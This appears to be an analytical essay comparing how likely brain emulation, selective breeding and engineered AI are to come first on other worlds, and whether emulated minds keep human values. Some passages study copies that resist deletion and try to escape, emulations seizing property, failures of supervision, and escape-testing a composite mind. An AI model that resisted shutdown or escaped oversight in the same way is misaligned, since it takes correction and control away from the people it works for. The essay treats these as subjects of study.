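An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. An arm surgically disconnected from the brain can still reach out normally when stimulated. To copy such an animal completely, technicians would have to scan the arms too, which are mostly muscle. If they left the arms out, the copy might lack part of the original's mind.

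A distributed nervous system would also help emulators. Relatively few nerve fibres connect each arm to the brain, so researchers could emulate a single arm and compare it with a living one. They might sell the emulated arm as a robot controller, which would give emulation the early income it lacks on Earth. AI developers could also borrow the principles of arm control, so it is hard to tell which technology would gain more.

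RNA editing would also make octopus brains harder to emulate. Octopus cells edit their RNA at tens of thousands of sites before making proteins from it, and many of these edits change when the water gets colder. Two neurons with the same shape and genes could therefore behave differently. A scan would have to capture the neurons' molecules as well as their wiring, a problem that an AI developer could ignore.

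Simpler signalling between brain cells would probably bring both emulation and AI forward, and could even lengthen AI's lead. When a crayfish flicks its tail to escape, part of the signal passes through electrical junctions, where current flows straight from one cell into the next. If a species' entire brain worked like this, its scientists would have far fewer chemicals to measure and probably fewer update rules to discover. That would make emulation easier, but AI developers could use those rules too, and sooner.

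Transparent tissue would help researchers find out how living neurons change, which seems to be the hardest part of brain emulation on Earth. *Danionella cerebrum*, a fish about 12 millimetres long, stays transparent as an adult and has no bone over its brain, so microscopes can record neurons deep inside it. A large transparent brain may be impossible because thicker tissue scatters more light, but a brain spread out in a thin sheet, like a jellyfish's nerve net, would avoid this problem. Long recordings of animals learning would also help AI developers, but they would help emulation researchers more, because emulation requires the details of particular cells as well as the general rules for how neurons change.

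Some animals also have tissue that is easy to preserve. Wood frogs survive winter with about two thirds of their body water frozen and no heartbeat. If an intelligent species could do this, its members could wait alive in a freezer until emulation was ready, and their families would have a reason to pay for emulation research. Freezing would help only a little with the technical work, since chemicals already preserve human brains well enough for an electron microscope, and it would not help AI development at all.

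Traits that make a brain easier to scan generally help only emulation, while traits that make it easier to understand also help AI. Understanding is probably scarcer than the ability to scan, so differences in biology are less likely to reverse the order than the variety of animal brains suggests.

### Species that are easier to breed

A species with suitable reproductive traits could finish a breeding programme before it conceived of AI. Short generations matter most, because they can cut a ten-generation programme from centuries to decades.

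Selective breeding can change laboratory animals quickly. In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began testing rats in a maze, then bred the best performers together and the worst together. By the seventh generation the two lines hardly overlapped. Later tests suggested that the "bright" rats were not more intelligent in general. They did no better in some other mazes, and differed from the "dull" rats in motivation and fearfulness. A society with a poor test of intelligence could also select for the wrong traits, and would take longer to notice.

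In 2013 a team in Sweden reported breeding guppies for larger and smaller brains. After two generations, the large-brained line had brains 9 percent bigger for their body size than the small-brained line, and its females did better at a simple counting task. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and about 19 percent fewer young. Breeding for larger brains might have similar drawbacks in an intelligent species, though better food and medicine could make up for some of them.

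Short generations may be rare among species that can build a civilization. Members have to live long enough to learn a craft or science and teach it, and animals with large brains tend to mature slowly. Octopuses are an exception, since they can solve mazes and open jars but mostly live only a year or two. However, an octopus mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young. A species that bred at age eight or ten and lived to forty would be a more plausible inventor, and ten generations would take it about a century.

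Selective breeding would also work faster in a species that has many young. If every female laid thousands of eggs and most of the young survived in captivity, breeders could select one candidate in a thousand instead of one in ten. The parents would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.5, the gain per generation would rise from 13 IQ points to about 25 on the human scale.

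Some social animals limit reproduction in ways few humans would accept. One queen and a few males produce all the young in a naked mole-rat colony that may have dozens of members or more. Honeybee workers choose which larvae to raise as queens. An intelligent species with habits like these could start a breeding programme without taking parenthood away from anyone who expected it.

Large heritable variation would also speed up breeding, because the gain in each generation is proportional to the spread of abilities. Humans have less genetic diversity than chimpanzees, so other species could easily have more than we do. A wide spread would also help AI indirectly, by producing more gifted programmers. An IQ of 175 is five standard deviations above the human average, and on a bell curve about one person in 3.5 million reaches it. If the standard deviation were 30 points instead of 15, about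 one in 160 would. But the species would also have had just as large a share of gifted breeders for thousands of years before it had programmers.

Apart from variation, these traits do little to speed up AI until enhanced minds exist, so they can change the order with less offsetting effect than most features of the brain. But they provide only an opportunity for enhancement, and a species whose members loved their own children as much as humans do might never take it.

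### Orders of invention in the Americas and Eurasia

People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago and had almost no contact with Eurasia for most of the time since. Yet when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, he found cities, markets, schools and law courts that he recognised. Spinney describes the two hemispheres as parallel cultural experiments. Their institutions were much alike, but their technologies had arrived in different orders.

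| Technology | Western Eurasia | Mesoamerica | Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelted copper | about 5000 BC | about AD 600–800 | about 700 BC |
| Wheeled vehicles | by 3500 BC | none | none |
| Writing | about 3300 BC | by 500 BC | none, but records on knotted cords |
| Bronze | by 3000 BC | about AD 1200 | AD 200–800 |
| Smelted iron | widespread by 1000 BC | none | none |

All the American entries describe the time before European contact, and many of the dates are approximate. In western Eurasia, smelting came about 1,700 years before writing. In Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and Central America, writing came at least 1,100 years before metalworking. The Inca had bronze tools but no written texts, and they ruled millions of people in the Andes. Such differences contradict the old idea that all societies develop in one sequence, as Observatory's *Advances in Archaeology Allow Us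 to Understand Political Evolution and Social Change* points out.

The reversal is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Mexican smiths probably learned metalworking from South American traders. The late date is when the craft reached Mexico, and local inventors might have discovered it earlier or later if nobody had brought it.

Where one technique depended on another, the order was the same in both hemispheres. Andean smiths were hammering natural copper and gold into foil between about 1410 and 1090 BC, according to *Ice-core evidence of earliest extensive copper metallurgy in the Andes* (Eichler, Gramlich and colleagues, 2017). A bead from about 1000 BC shows that someone could melt copper by then. Pollution in the ice of a Bolivian glacier points to large-scale smelting from about 700 BC, and bronze followed in the first millennium AD. Eurasian smiths also went from hammering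 to smelting to bronze. Andean smelters started with the easier oxide and carbonate ores and used sulphide ores much later, because they had to roast those before smelting.

Metalworking and writing have few requirements in common, so they could come in either order. Emulation and AI share many more, and because emulation depends on machine learning, it is less likely to come before AI on almost any world. Selective breeding needs no such technology and could begin at almost any time after a species starts farming. Given this history, it is easier to believe that enhancement came first on some worlds than that emulation did.

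Human history also contains some evidence against early breeding. Farming developed independently in about a dozen regions, according to Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. People in the Americas bred maize from a wild grass, so they understood selection as well as anyone in Eurasia did. Yet no society in either hemisphere bred people for intelligence over many generations. These separate histories are stronger evidence than a single history would be, but weaker than the histories of a dozen alien species, because all these farmers shared human feelings about sex and children.

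Knowing how something works doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Craftsmen in Veracruz, on Mexico's Gulf coast, put wheels on small clay animals between AD 600 and 900. Such figures are the only evidence of wheels in Mesoamerica, according to the Princeton University Art Museum's *Wheeled feline*, which suggests that wheels weren't used more widely partly because there were no horses or oxen. In Europe, miners may have invented the wheel for their work nearly 6,000 years ago. Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024) used a structural model to support this theory in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*.

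Draught animals may even have affected writing. Shin and colleagues analysed 285 states and smaller societies from 30 regions in the historical database Seshat. On average, a society first grew in population and territory, then improved its writing, money and record-keeping, and then grew again. Few of the American societies in the sample became large enough to enter the middle stage. Shin and colleagues think the main reason was a shortage of animals that could carry people or heavy loads, which made large territories hard to govern. Only the Inca state, which had llamas to carry goods and knotted cords to keep accounts, reached the last stage. However, the sample includes only six American regions and leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs.

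Size is only part of the explanation. In a study announced by the Field Museum (2022), Mesoamerican centres with more elaborate writing and calculation tended to be more autocratic. Whether pack animals or autocrats mattered more, the timing of writing depended on causes largely unrelated to how hard it is to invent. On another world, similar accidents could determine whether rulers and investors had more use for artificial intelligence or for brain emulation.

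Other researchers emphasise how regular history is. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, reports that Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, captured 79 percent of the variation among 536 societies with a single scale of complexity. That still leaves plenty of room for different orders of development. Shin and colleagues illustrated this by plotting points along a wave, where one straight line captured 98 percent of the variation but did not show the wave at all. Turchin's scale also fits some important cases poorly. Scheidel mentions the Inca empire, whose rapid expansion can hardly be explained by llamas.

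Anthropologists have also tried to infer the order in which traits developed by comparing societies at a single moment, assuming that the most widespread traits are the oldest. *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales* disputes this method on logical grounds and checks it against the recorded histories of 40 Mexican communities. A survey of alien civilizations would have the same weakness. Even if many had AI and few had emulations, it wouldn't follow that AI came first in those with both.

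In *The Contours of Cultural Evolution*, Ortman, Blair and Peregrine compare societies to a gas. Each molecule takes an unpredictable path, but the gas as a whole obeys a simple law. Likewise, the broad course of social evolution can be regular even if its details are accidents. A lead of 30 years is 0.25% of the roughly 12,000 years since farming began, so these regularities could hold on every inhabited planet without determining which of two technologies came first by 30 years.

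### What simultaneous inventions show

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. If so, one might expect every civilization to follow roughly the same path.

But most of these inventors shared a culture. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both thought of natural selection. Both were English naturalists who had travelled in the tropics, and both drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took their telephone designs to the same patent office on the same day. Such cases show that people with the same knowledge and problems often take the same next step, but they are weak evidence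 of what people who started with different knowledge would do.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) also observed, in defence of the theory, that scientists who are far apart can make the same discovery because they respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. He warned, however, that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If only a few people work on a problem, a discovery may take a long time.

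A simple model shows how often possible discoveries could go unmade. Suppose the number of people who make each possible discovery in some period follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with an average of one. Then 26 percent of the possible discoveries have two or more finders, 37 percent have one and 37 percent have none. A historian would find many simultaneous discoveries, even though nobody had made more than a third of the possible ones.

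Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for such cases among more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if each had independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. This is a loose test, since two papers can displace an older one for different reasons. Their results support Merton on the importance of historical context, but the number of finders per discovery had a longer tail than a Poisson distribution. In a long-tailed distribution with the same average, a few discoveries have very many finders, and more discoveries have none than in a Poisson distribution. In a geometric distribution with that average, for example, half have none.

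A single missed idea could delay brain emulation much longer than AI, because fewer than 500 people work on emulation, while AI has so many researchers that another will probably find the idea soon. The English scientist Henry Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781 but never published it, and Georg Ohm announced it in 1827. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. These delays of 46 and 34 years are as long as AI's probable lead on Earth, and they happened within one scientific culture.

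A technology that needs several discoveries can't arrive until the last one is made, so a long delay in any of them is enough to hold it up. On a world where brain research was fashionable and computing was not, AI could be the technology that is delayed.

### Counting from one case

A rough estimate can ignore all the biology and history and simply count Earth. Let q be the share of civilizations that reach AI first. Someone who starts with no idea what q is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of seeing one AI-first world is q, so after seeing one, the probability density of q becomes 2q. Its average is

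∫ 2q² dq = 2/3

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This leaves 1/3 for all other orders.

The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives more weight to values of q near 0 and 1. It suits someone who suspects that nearly all civilizations go the same way. After one AI-first case, the average of q is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for other orders.

These figures are illustrations and depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If we list emulation first and enhancement first as separate possibilities, and treat every division of probability among the three orders as equally likely, then after one observed AI-first case the other two orders have a combined probability of 1/2. The result changes because we described the alternatives in more detail, even though the evidence is the same.

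The order on Earth isn't settled yet either. If AI has a 95 percent chance of coming first here, the uniform prior's estimate of the chance that another world has a different order rises from about 33 percent to 35 percent. This change is much smaller than the difference between the priors' estimates.

Earlier arguments could also shape the prior. They might make someone as confident in AI as if it had come first on nine of ten observed worlds. Counting Earth as an eleventh world would then leave only a 1 in 11 chance of another order. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the arguments rather than from Earth.

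### A model of AI's lead

Counting which technology came first ignores the size of the lead, so a slightly better model includes it. Let L be the number of years by which AI precedes emulation on a given world, negative if emulation comes first. Suppose that L follows a bell curve across worlds, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that Earth's L is 30.

Suppose also that σ is known and that, before looking at Earth, every value of μ seemed equally likely. After looking, the best guess for μ is 30, with an uncertainty of σ, because Earth could be that far from the average. The next world can differ from the average by a further σ. The two variances add up to 2σ², so the chance that emulation comes first on the next world is

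P(L < 0) = Φ(−30 / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that is below a certain value. With a σ of 15 years, this is Φ(−1.41), or 8 percent. The table also gives the results for longer and shorter leads on Earth.

| Standard deviation between worlds | If Earth's lead is 20 years | 30 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 17% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 30 years | 32% | 24% | 8% |
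| 60 years | 41% | 36% | 24% |

For a 30-year AI lead on Earth, the chance of emulation coming first on another world ranges from 8 to 36 percent depending on the spread σ, which we can't measure from a single world. The chance is almost zero when σ is very small and approaches 50 percent as σ grows, because Earth's lead becomes negligible compared with the differences between worlds. In this model, the chance can't exceed 50 percent as long as AI leads on Earth.

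The bell curve also assumes that very unusual worlds are extremely rare. The Cauchy distribution has a similar shape but allows many more of them. With the middle half of worlds in the same range as under each of the three bell curves, it puts emulation first on 19, 30 and 39 percent of worlds when AI has a 30-year lead. The choice of distribution matters most when the spread is small, because a few very unusual species can then account for most of the cases in which emulation comes first.

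One way to choose σ is to add up guesses about what causes the differences. Suppose luck in research typically shifts the lead by 15 years, and a tenfold difference in the cost of mapping a brain shifts it by 17. Differences in what societies want to pay for might shift it by another 20. If these causes are independent, their squares add, and the total is

σ = √(15² + 17² + 20²) ≈ 30 years

which corresponds to a 24 percent chance that emulation comes first. All three inputs are guesses. Halving or doubling them together gives 8 or 36 percent.

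Differences in the general pace of research should not count towards σ. If everything on a world took ten times as long, AI's lead would grow from 30 years to 300, but AI would still come first. The spread in calendar years could therefore be huge even if the order rarely changed.

The model leaves out cognitive enhancement. A bell curve around a 30-year lead makes no sense for selective breeding, which could come thousands of years before computers on one world and never on another. A better estimate would require knowing how often intelligent species are willing to control who has children, and nobody has data on that for any species but humans.

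### Shared physics

Every civilization has the same physics and mathematics, so some of AI's advantages over emulation, such as needing less computing, should exist everywhere. Suppose AI's lead on a world is

L = c + b

where c comes from causes that all worlds share and b from local biology, economics and luck. The c corresponds to the average μ in the model, and σ measures how much b varies. If c accounts for most of Earth's 30 years and b is usually small, the human case is a good guide to the rest.

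Good arguments about physics could also determine c, the average lead, without evidence from Earth. If they established that it was exactly 30 years, the chances of emulation coming first would fall from 8, 24 and 36 percent to 2, 16 and 31 percent. When the spread is large, even knowing the average exactly changes the answer only a little. More reliable information about how much brains and economies differ across worlds would therefore be more useful than another argument that AI is easier on average.

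Shared physics would support a different conclusion if AI's lead on Earth were mostly an accident. Demand for video games and a large stock of digital text helped AI here, and both are part of b. Without them, the lead might have been 15 years instead of 30, and the part that applies to other worlds would also be smaller.

### Who is in a position to ask

The human case may also be a biased sample, because only some civilizations can ask this question while still unenhanced. On a world where breeding produced much more intelligent people a thousand years before the first computer, everyone who wonders about AI has already been enhanced. Unenhanced people who live among computers, as humans do, must therefore be on a world where breeding didn't come first.

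This makes it hard to learn from the fact that humans never bred themselves for intelligence. If we take as given that unenhanced people exist to ask the question, they would see a history without early breeding whether 1 percent or 99 percent of civilizations had bred first, so their history is no evidence of how many did.

Another approach, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random member of the group of all people who ask the question, enhanced or not. If 90 percent of that group were enhanced, only one asker in ten would be unenhanced, as humans are, so being unenhanced would be some evidence that early breeding is rare. Philosophers disagree about who belongs in the group, and the answer depends on that choice. Humans would look very unusual if the group included the vast populations that enhanced or emulated civilizations might later have.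 If it included only people who live before any of the three technologies, being unenhanced would again provide no evidence.

The bias is weaker for emulation and AI. Both come after computers, so people can compare them in advance whichever comes first. But more people have time to ask which will come first if their world takes five centuries to get from its first computer to its first artificial mind than if it takes eighty years, so a random asker is more likely to live on a slow world. This changes the order the asker should expect only if slow worlds tend to favour one technology, perhaps because cautious civilizations delay AI while their neuroscientists catch up.

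Survival would bias the sample much more after the technologies had arrived. Suppose half of all civilizations reach AI first, a third of those die out as a result, and all the others survive. Then only 40 percent of the survivors would have reached AI first. Humans haven't gone through this filter yet, so it can't explain why AI is ahead on Earth, but it would mislead anyone who tried to learn the usual order by contacting older civilizations.

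## Whether emulated and enhanced minds keep their makers' values

Reaching emulation or strong enhancement before AI protects a civilization's values only if the new minds share them. Supporters of emulation often assume that they would. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

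1. The people whom a civilization copies have its values.
2. The copies keep those values.
3. The values survive when the copies become faster, more numerous and cleverer.
4. The minds that gain power are representative of the civilization.

Any living person has values, but a civilization's values also depend on things outside people's minds, so the first premise may be less safe than it looks. For example, an official may refuse bribes partly out of conscience and partly because a court could send him to prison, and a scan of his brain would not copy the court.

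Schons expects the first emulation to combine data from many brains rather than copy a single one. Averaging the synapses of a thousand people might not average their values, just as averaging a thousand novels letter by letter would not produce a typical novel. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds such a composite, called Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma is too incoherent to have real beliefs or desires. The company needs the equivalent of several million years of trial and error to make her think clearly, and only then can it find out what she wants.

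### Copying errors and character

If a civilization copied one person's wiring perfectly but got the update rules slightly wrong, the copy would wake up with the person's memories and opinions. But each new experience would change it a little differently than it would have changed the original.

Long-term drug use suggests what could follow, because many drugs act on the chemistry behind those rules. Antidepressants can change how strongly people react to emotional events, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. They want something they didn't want before, though they are still recognisably themselves.

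Small errors matter most if they push in the same direction. If wrong rules made a copy less patient by a thousandth of a standard deviation each day, after ten years of its own time it would be 3.65 standard deviations less patient, an extreme reached by fewer than one person in 5,000. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of 0.001 × √3,650, or 0.06 standard deviations. Feedback in living brains also pulls them back towards normal, and it would limit the drift if the copy reproduced it correctly.

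Intelligence may be more robust than character. Some people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak well. This fits Bostrom's point, summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, that inheriting human values may require a more faithful copy than doing useful work. A firm could test a copied accountant's bookkeeping in an afternoon but might need years to find out whether she still keeps her promises, so a firm in a hurry would start selling her work before it knew.

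A poor brain emulation would usually be a smaller failure than a misaligned AI, since even a badly medicated person is much closer to their old self than an AI that only wants paper clips is to anyone. The exception would be an emulation whose errors put it in a state that no living brain can enter. Nobody has observed how such a mind would behave.

### Faster, more numerous and cleverer

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, so emulations would go through about a thousand years of history in one human year. At that speed, changes that are unlikely in any one generation become likely within a few human years. In a review of the book on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, and calculates that the chance over a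 human year would be around 40 percent. This implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.39, and it treats each generation's decision as independent. The same calculation applies to any loss of values that is rare in one generation and hard to reverse.

Speed also makes supervision harder. A reader commenting on a later post by Caplan (2016) pointed out that an owner who checked on fast emulated workers once a day would see them once every three or four years of the workers' time, about as often as merchants once saw sailors on the longest voyages. The first emulations would probably run closer to human speed, so their makers would have more time to notice a problem.

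Copying creates conflicts even between minds with identical values. Two copies of the same woman both love her husband and think of her house as home. Values about *my* family or *my* future refer to different things in each copy, and the copies will diverge further as they have different experiences.

Making a copy cleverer is riskier. Bostrom calls this approach augmentation, according to *Superintelligence 14*, another set of reading-group notes. The makers start with a creature that has good motives and raise its intelligence, so they don't have to design any motives. But raising its intelligence could change those motives. The mind might learn that fish feel pain and stop eating them, which most people would call growth, or the alteration might damage whatever made it care about pain. One commenter on the notes mentions that brain injuries can change character dramatically, and fears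 that added abilities could destabilise a mind's control over itself.

The makers of an enhanced mind might be unable to tell whether a change in its values was growth or damage. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that present humans may be as badly equipped to understand the concerns of radically enhanced people as chimpanzees are to understand human philosophy. The enhanced mind might also change its values deliberately. Koene, an advocate of emulation, argues in *Embracing competitive developments* (2011) that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms.

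A careful civilization would enhance a copy in small steps and have unaltered copies judge each altered one. If each step had a 99 percent chance of leaving the values intact, they would have a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 steps. A slow drift can also go unnoticed when each step is small. English changed so gradually that speakers could always understand their grandparents, yet few can now read *Beowulf* without a translation.

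Hanson expects only a limited set of useful changes, because in his scenario people learn to copy brains long before they understand them. That ignorance would protect values, since nobody can rebuild a mind's motives without knowing how they work. The protection would be incomplete, however, because someone with a million copies could try alterations blindly and keep whichever copies do the best work.

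### Groups of copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to die for a shared purpose. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for an ant colony.

The advantage comes from deleting copies freely. Suppose a programmer does her best work in the first hour after a good night's sleep. A firm could save her emulation just after it wakes, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done, so that every hour of work is her best. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A firm could also try a different training method or software change on each of a thousand copies and keep only the best. Most software changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally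 ill, so the firm would delete many of them. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable to them. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as the loss of a day's memories. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept the risk of death.

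The market would then spread these attitudes. Firms would make more copies until wages fell to the cost of the computers that run them. A slightly more productive group could then outbid the others for computers, and copies that insisted on surviving could no longer afford to run. A country could forbid the practice, but its rivals might overtake it within months if their economies doubled every few weeks. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, because they could replace their dead from saved copies even if a war killed 90 percent of them while destroying the enemy. A population of individuals would see such losses as a catastrophe.

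The same methods could preserve values extremely well. A firm could test copies in staged situations, inspect their software, and replace each one with a fresh copy before its views drifted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could keep stored values unchanged for millions of years. However, the civilization would be preserving the values of the people who minded deletion least, including any moral mistakes they had made.

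Hanson disagrees with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. Families and small teams often share values closely, but nations rarely do, which suggests that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. A mind's values may also be tangled up with everything else it has learned, in which case they couldn't be stored in a small file that every copy shares. If a firm kept resetting its workers to one template, it would lose what they had learned in different jobs. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same gains, because a copy could agree before its creation to end when it no longer earns enough to support itself.

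This is a good reply to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world. It is a weaker argument that ordinary attitudes to death would survive, because most emulations in Hanson's own scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task. Hanson and Shulman agree that the economy would favour people who can accept ending this way, but they disagree about how much else the copies would have to share.

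### Hanson's economy of copied workers

*The Age of Em* describes an economy in which about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, earn most of the wages. Competition pushes nearly all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of running a copy. The successful clans are as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and their members might work 12 hours of each subjective day. Hanson expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and religious.

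He also expects poverty to push them towards the values of farming societies. They would care more about honour, order, hierarchy and work than people in rich countries do, and less about sharing, leisure and variety. Whether the values have survived depends on how precisely one describes them. A modern liberal and a medieval peasant might disagree about whether this civilization had lost its values or recovered them.

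Competition would select most strongly against values that take time or money to act on. An emulation that spent a tenth of its working hours on music would have to be 11 percent more productive during the remaining hours to match a rival with no interest in music. Honesty towards colleagues might make up for the time or money it takes. *Economic consequences of AGI* describes an extreme version of this competition from an essay by Bostrom, in which efficient minds with no culture outcompete those that have it until nothing we care about remains, and only a single world authority could prevent this.

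Hanson's forecast is milder because he thinks minds are too complex to strip down like that. He expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, but few complete losses, and he expects the features that support social life to last longest. Both forecasts could be right at different times. Competition would at first select among existing people, who all have some culture. It could remove that culture only after someone had learned to edit minds much more freely.

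Caplan thinks employers would choose a different kind of person. In his Econlib review, he asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later post, he adds that whoever controls the scanning decides which brains to copy and what kind of life the copies wake up in. He expects most emulations to be effectively slaves. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from it. If Caplan is right, the emulations' own values would hardly matter, because the future would follow their owners' wishes. The makers would then rely on obedience, which they would also want from an AI.

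### One ruler or one firm

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects a few hundred to a thousand scans to provide all the variety in values that the economy needs. A thousand people chosen at random could represent a civilization fairly well, since a random poll of that size is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But the people scanned in his scenario are not chosen at random, and an economy needs much less variety than a fair sample would provide.

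Suppose the ruler of ten billion people owns the only scanner and uses it to make a perfect copy of himself. Within a year, a billion copies run the army, the police and the tax office. He would probably have to limit how long each copy ran, because every copy would remember being the ruler and might want the throne. A loyal general might therefore be a better template. Either way, the ruler would no longer depend, as human dictators do, on people who may refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Copies that a ruler had tested for obedience and reset every evening would be much less likely to refuse.

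Shulman imagines a copy watching every other resident, which could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Even if the copying worked perfectly, one man's values could last indefinitely under this system while everyone else's lost all influence, so the civilization's values would be gone. The result would be much better in a species whose members care about nearly the same things. If they were all born to one queen and raised in the same nest, a scan of any of them might represent the rest quite well.

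A firm that scans 5,000 of its staff would start with a more varied but still biased sample. It hired these people for their skills, and because scanning kills them, the volunteers would mostly be people who believe that a copy of them *is* them. That alone might exclude a large part of the population, including many religious believers. The most productive few might then found the largest clans, since Hanson expects the first people scanned to have an advantage. If the copies gained control of the firm, a few dozen engineers could have more influence on the future than any parliament. If the shareholders kept control, the result would depend on them, and they are no more representative.

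### Enhanced children

Enhanced biological minds avoid most of these problems. They have ordinary brain chemistry, think at ordinary speed and can't copy themselves. They also grow up among their own people, who have about twenty years to teach them and to notice if something is wrong.

Selection for intelligence could still change their character, because the same genes may affect both. If the two traits are equally heritable, the change in a second trait is

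ΔY = r × ΔX

where ΔX is the gain in intelligence, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and both changes are in standard deviations. Choosing one embryo for a gain of 6 IQ points, or 0.4 standard deviations, would hardly matter. With an r of −0.2, a child's expected compassion would fall by 0.08. But ten generations of breeding might add 108 points, or 7.2 standard deviations, and compassion would then fall by 1.44. The average member of the new population would be less compassionate than over 90 percent of their ancestors. If r were +0.2, they would be *more* compassionate than over 90 percent. Nobody knows the sign of r for another species, and a breeder could measure it only with a good test of compassion. Tryon's maze-bred rats also came to differ in temperament.

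Ordinary cultural change would also alter values during a 250-year breeding programme, so it would be unfair to blame enhancement for every difference. Few people today share the views on slavery, religion and women's rights that were common in 1776, and those views changed without genetic intervention.

Repeated selection in a laboratory would produce the same genetic change without the generations in between. In ordinary breeding, parents raise children who average about 11 points above the parents' generation. After ten rounds in the laboratory, parents might raise children 40 points or more above themselves, who could out-argue them by the age of eight. Clever children often love and learn from less clever parents, but no one has tested whether this holds across so large a gap.

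Adults could alter their own values too. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce expects genetically enhanced people to use new drugs to precisely control their moods, motivation and thinking. Competition could also shape the values of enhanced groups, though much more slowly than those of emulations. Branwen's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines competing clans of biological clones, in which clans with strong solidarity invest in the next generation and short-sighted individualists die out.

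As with emulation, the result also depends on who takes part. If only the rich can afford enhancement, or a government chooses the parents, the cleverest generation will inherit a narrow set of values, though everyone else would have a few decades to object.

### Testing a copy against its original

Emulation still has an advantage over engineered AI, because a copy starts with the values of an actual person and testers know which answers to expect. Before the scan, they could record how a volunteer responds to thousands of moral choices, then give the copy the same choices. They could compare any differences with how much the volunteer's own answers varied from week to week. AI developers can also test an AI repeatedly, but they have no original whose answers it should match. This is a good reason to think, as the Foresight Institute report does, that emulations are "potentially easier to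 align".

The comparison has limits. Scanning kills the volunteer, so testers can't ask the original anything they forgot to ask beforehand. Tests on animals could show whether a mouse's memories and fears survive copying, but not whether a person's sense of justice does. Once the makers raise a copy's intelligence well above the original's, no recorded answer shows what the original would have wanted with those abilities.

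Thorough testing could also be cruel. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, the company tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind until she behaves. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. The testing takes billions of subjective years. Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as a prediction, and she is a harder case than a faithful copy of one decent person, who would need much less correction. But even a civilization that values kindness might have to mistreat its copies to make sure that they shared that value. Developers use some of the same methods on AI, but a mind like Emma's is much more likely to be conscious.

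The alignment problem is therefore much smaller for a faithful, unmodified copy of a decent person, because nobody has to specify or instil that person's values. A whole civilization would mostly face other problems instead: choosing whom to copy, keeping the copies faithful as they change, and restraining competition between them. Shulman proposes carefully selecting and testing the first emulations, then having them build a world authority before competition changes them. This would also give enormous power to whoever selected them.

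Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four premises has the same chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. If that chance is 90 percent, then k, the chance that the new minds keep the old values, is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If it is 70 percent, k is 24 percent. k might be near 66 percent for a united and patient civilization, and near 24 percent for one whose firms or armies were racing each other. Moderate enhancement would probably give a higher k than either, because it changes minds less and gives a society more time to respond.

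## What happens when engineered AI arrives later

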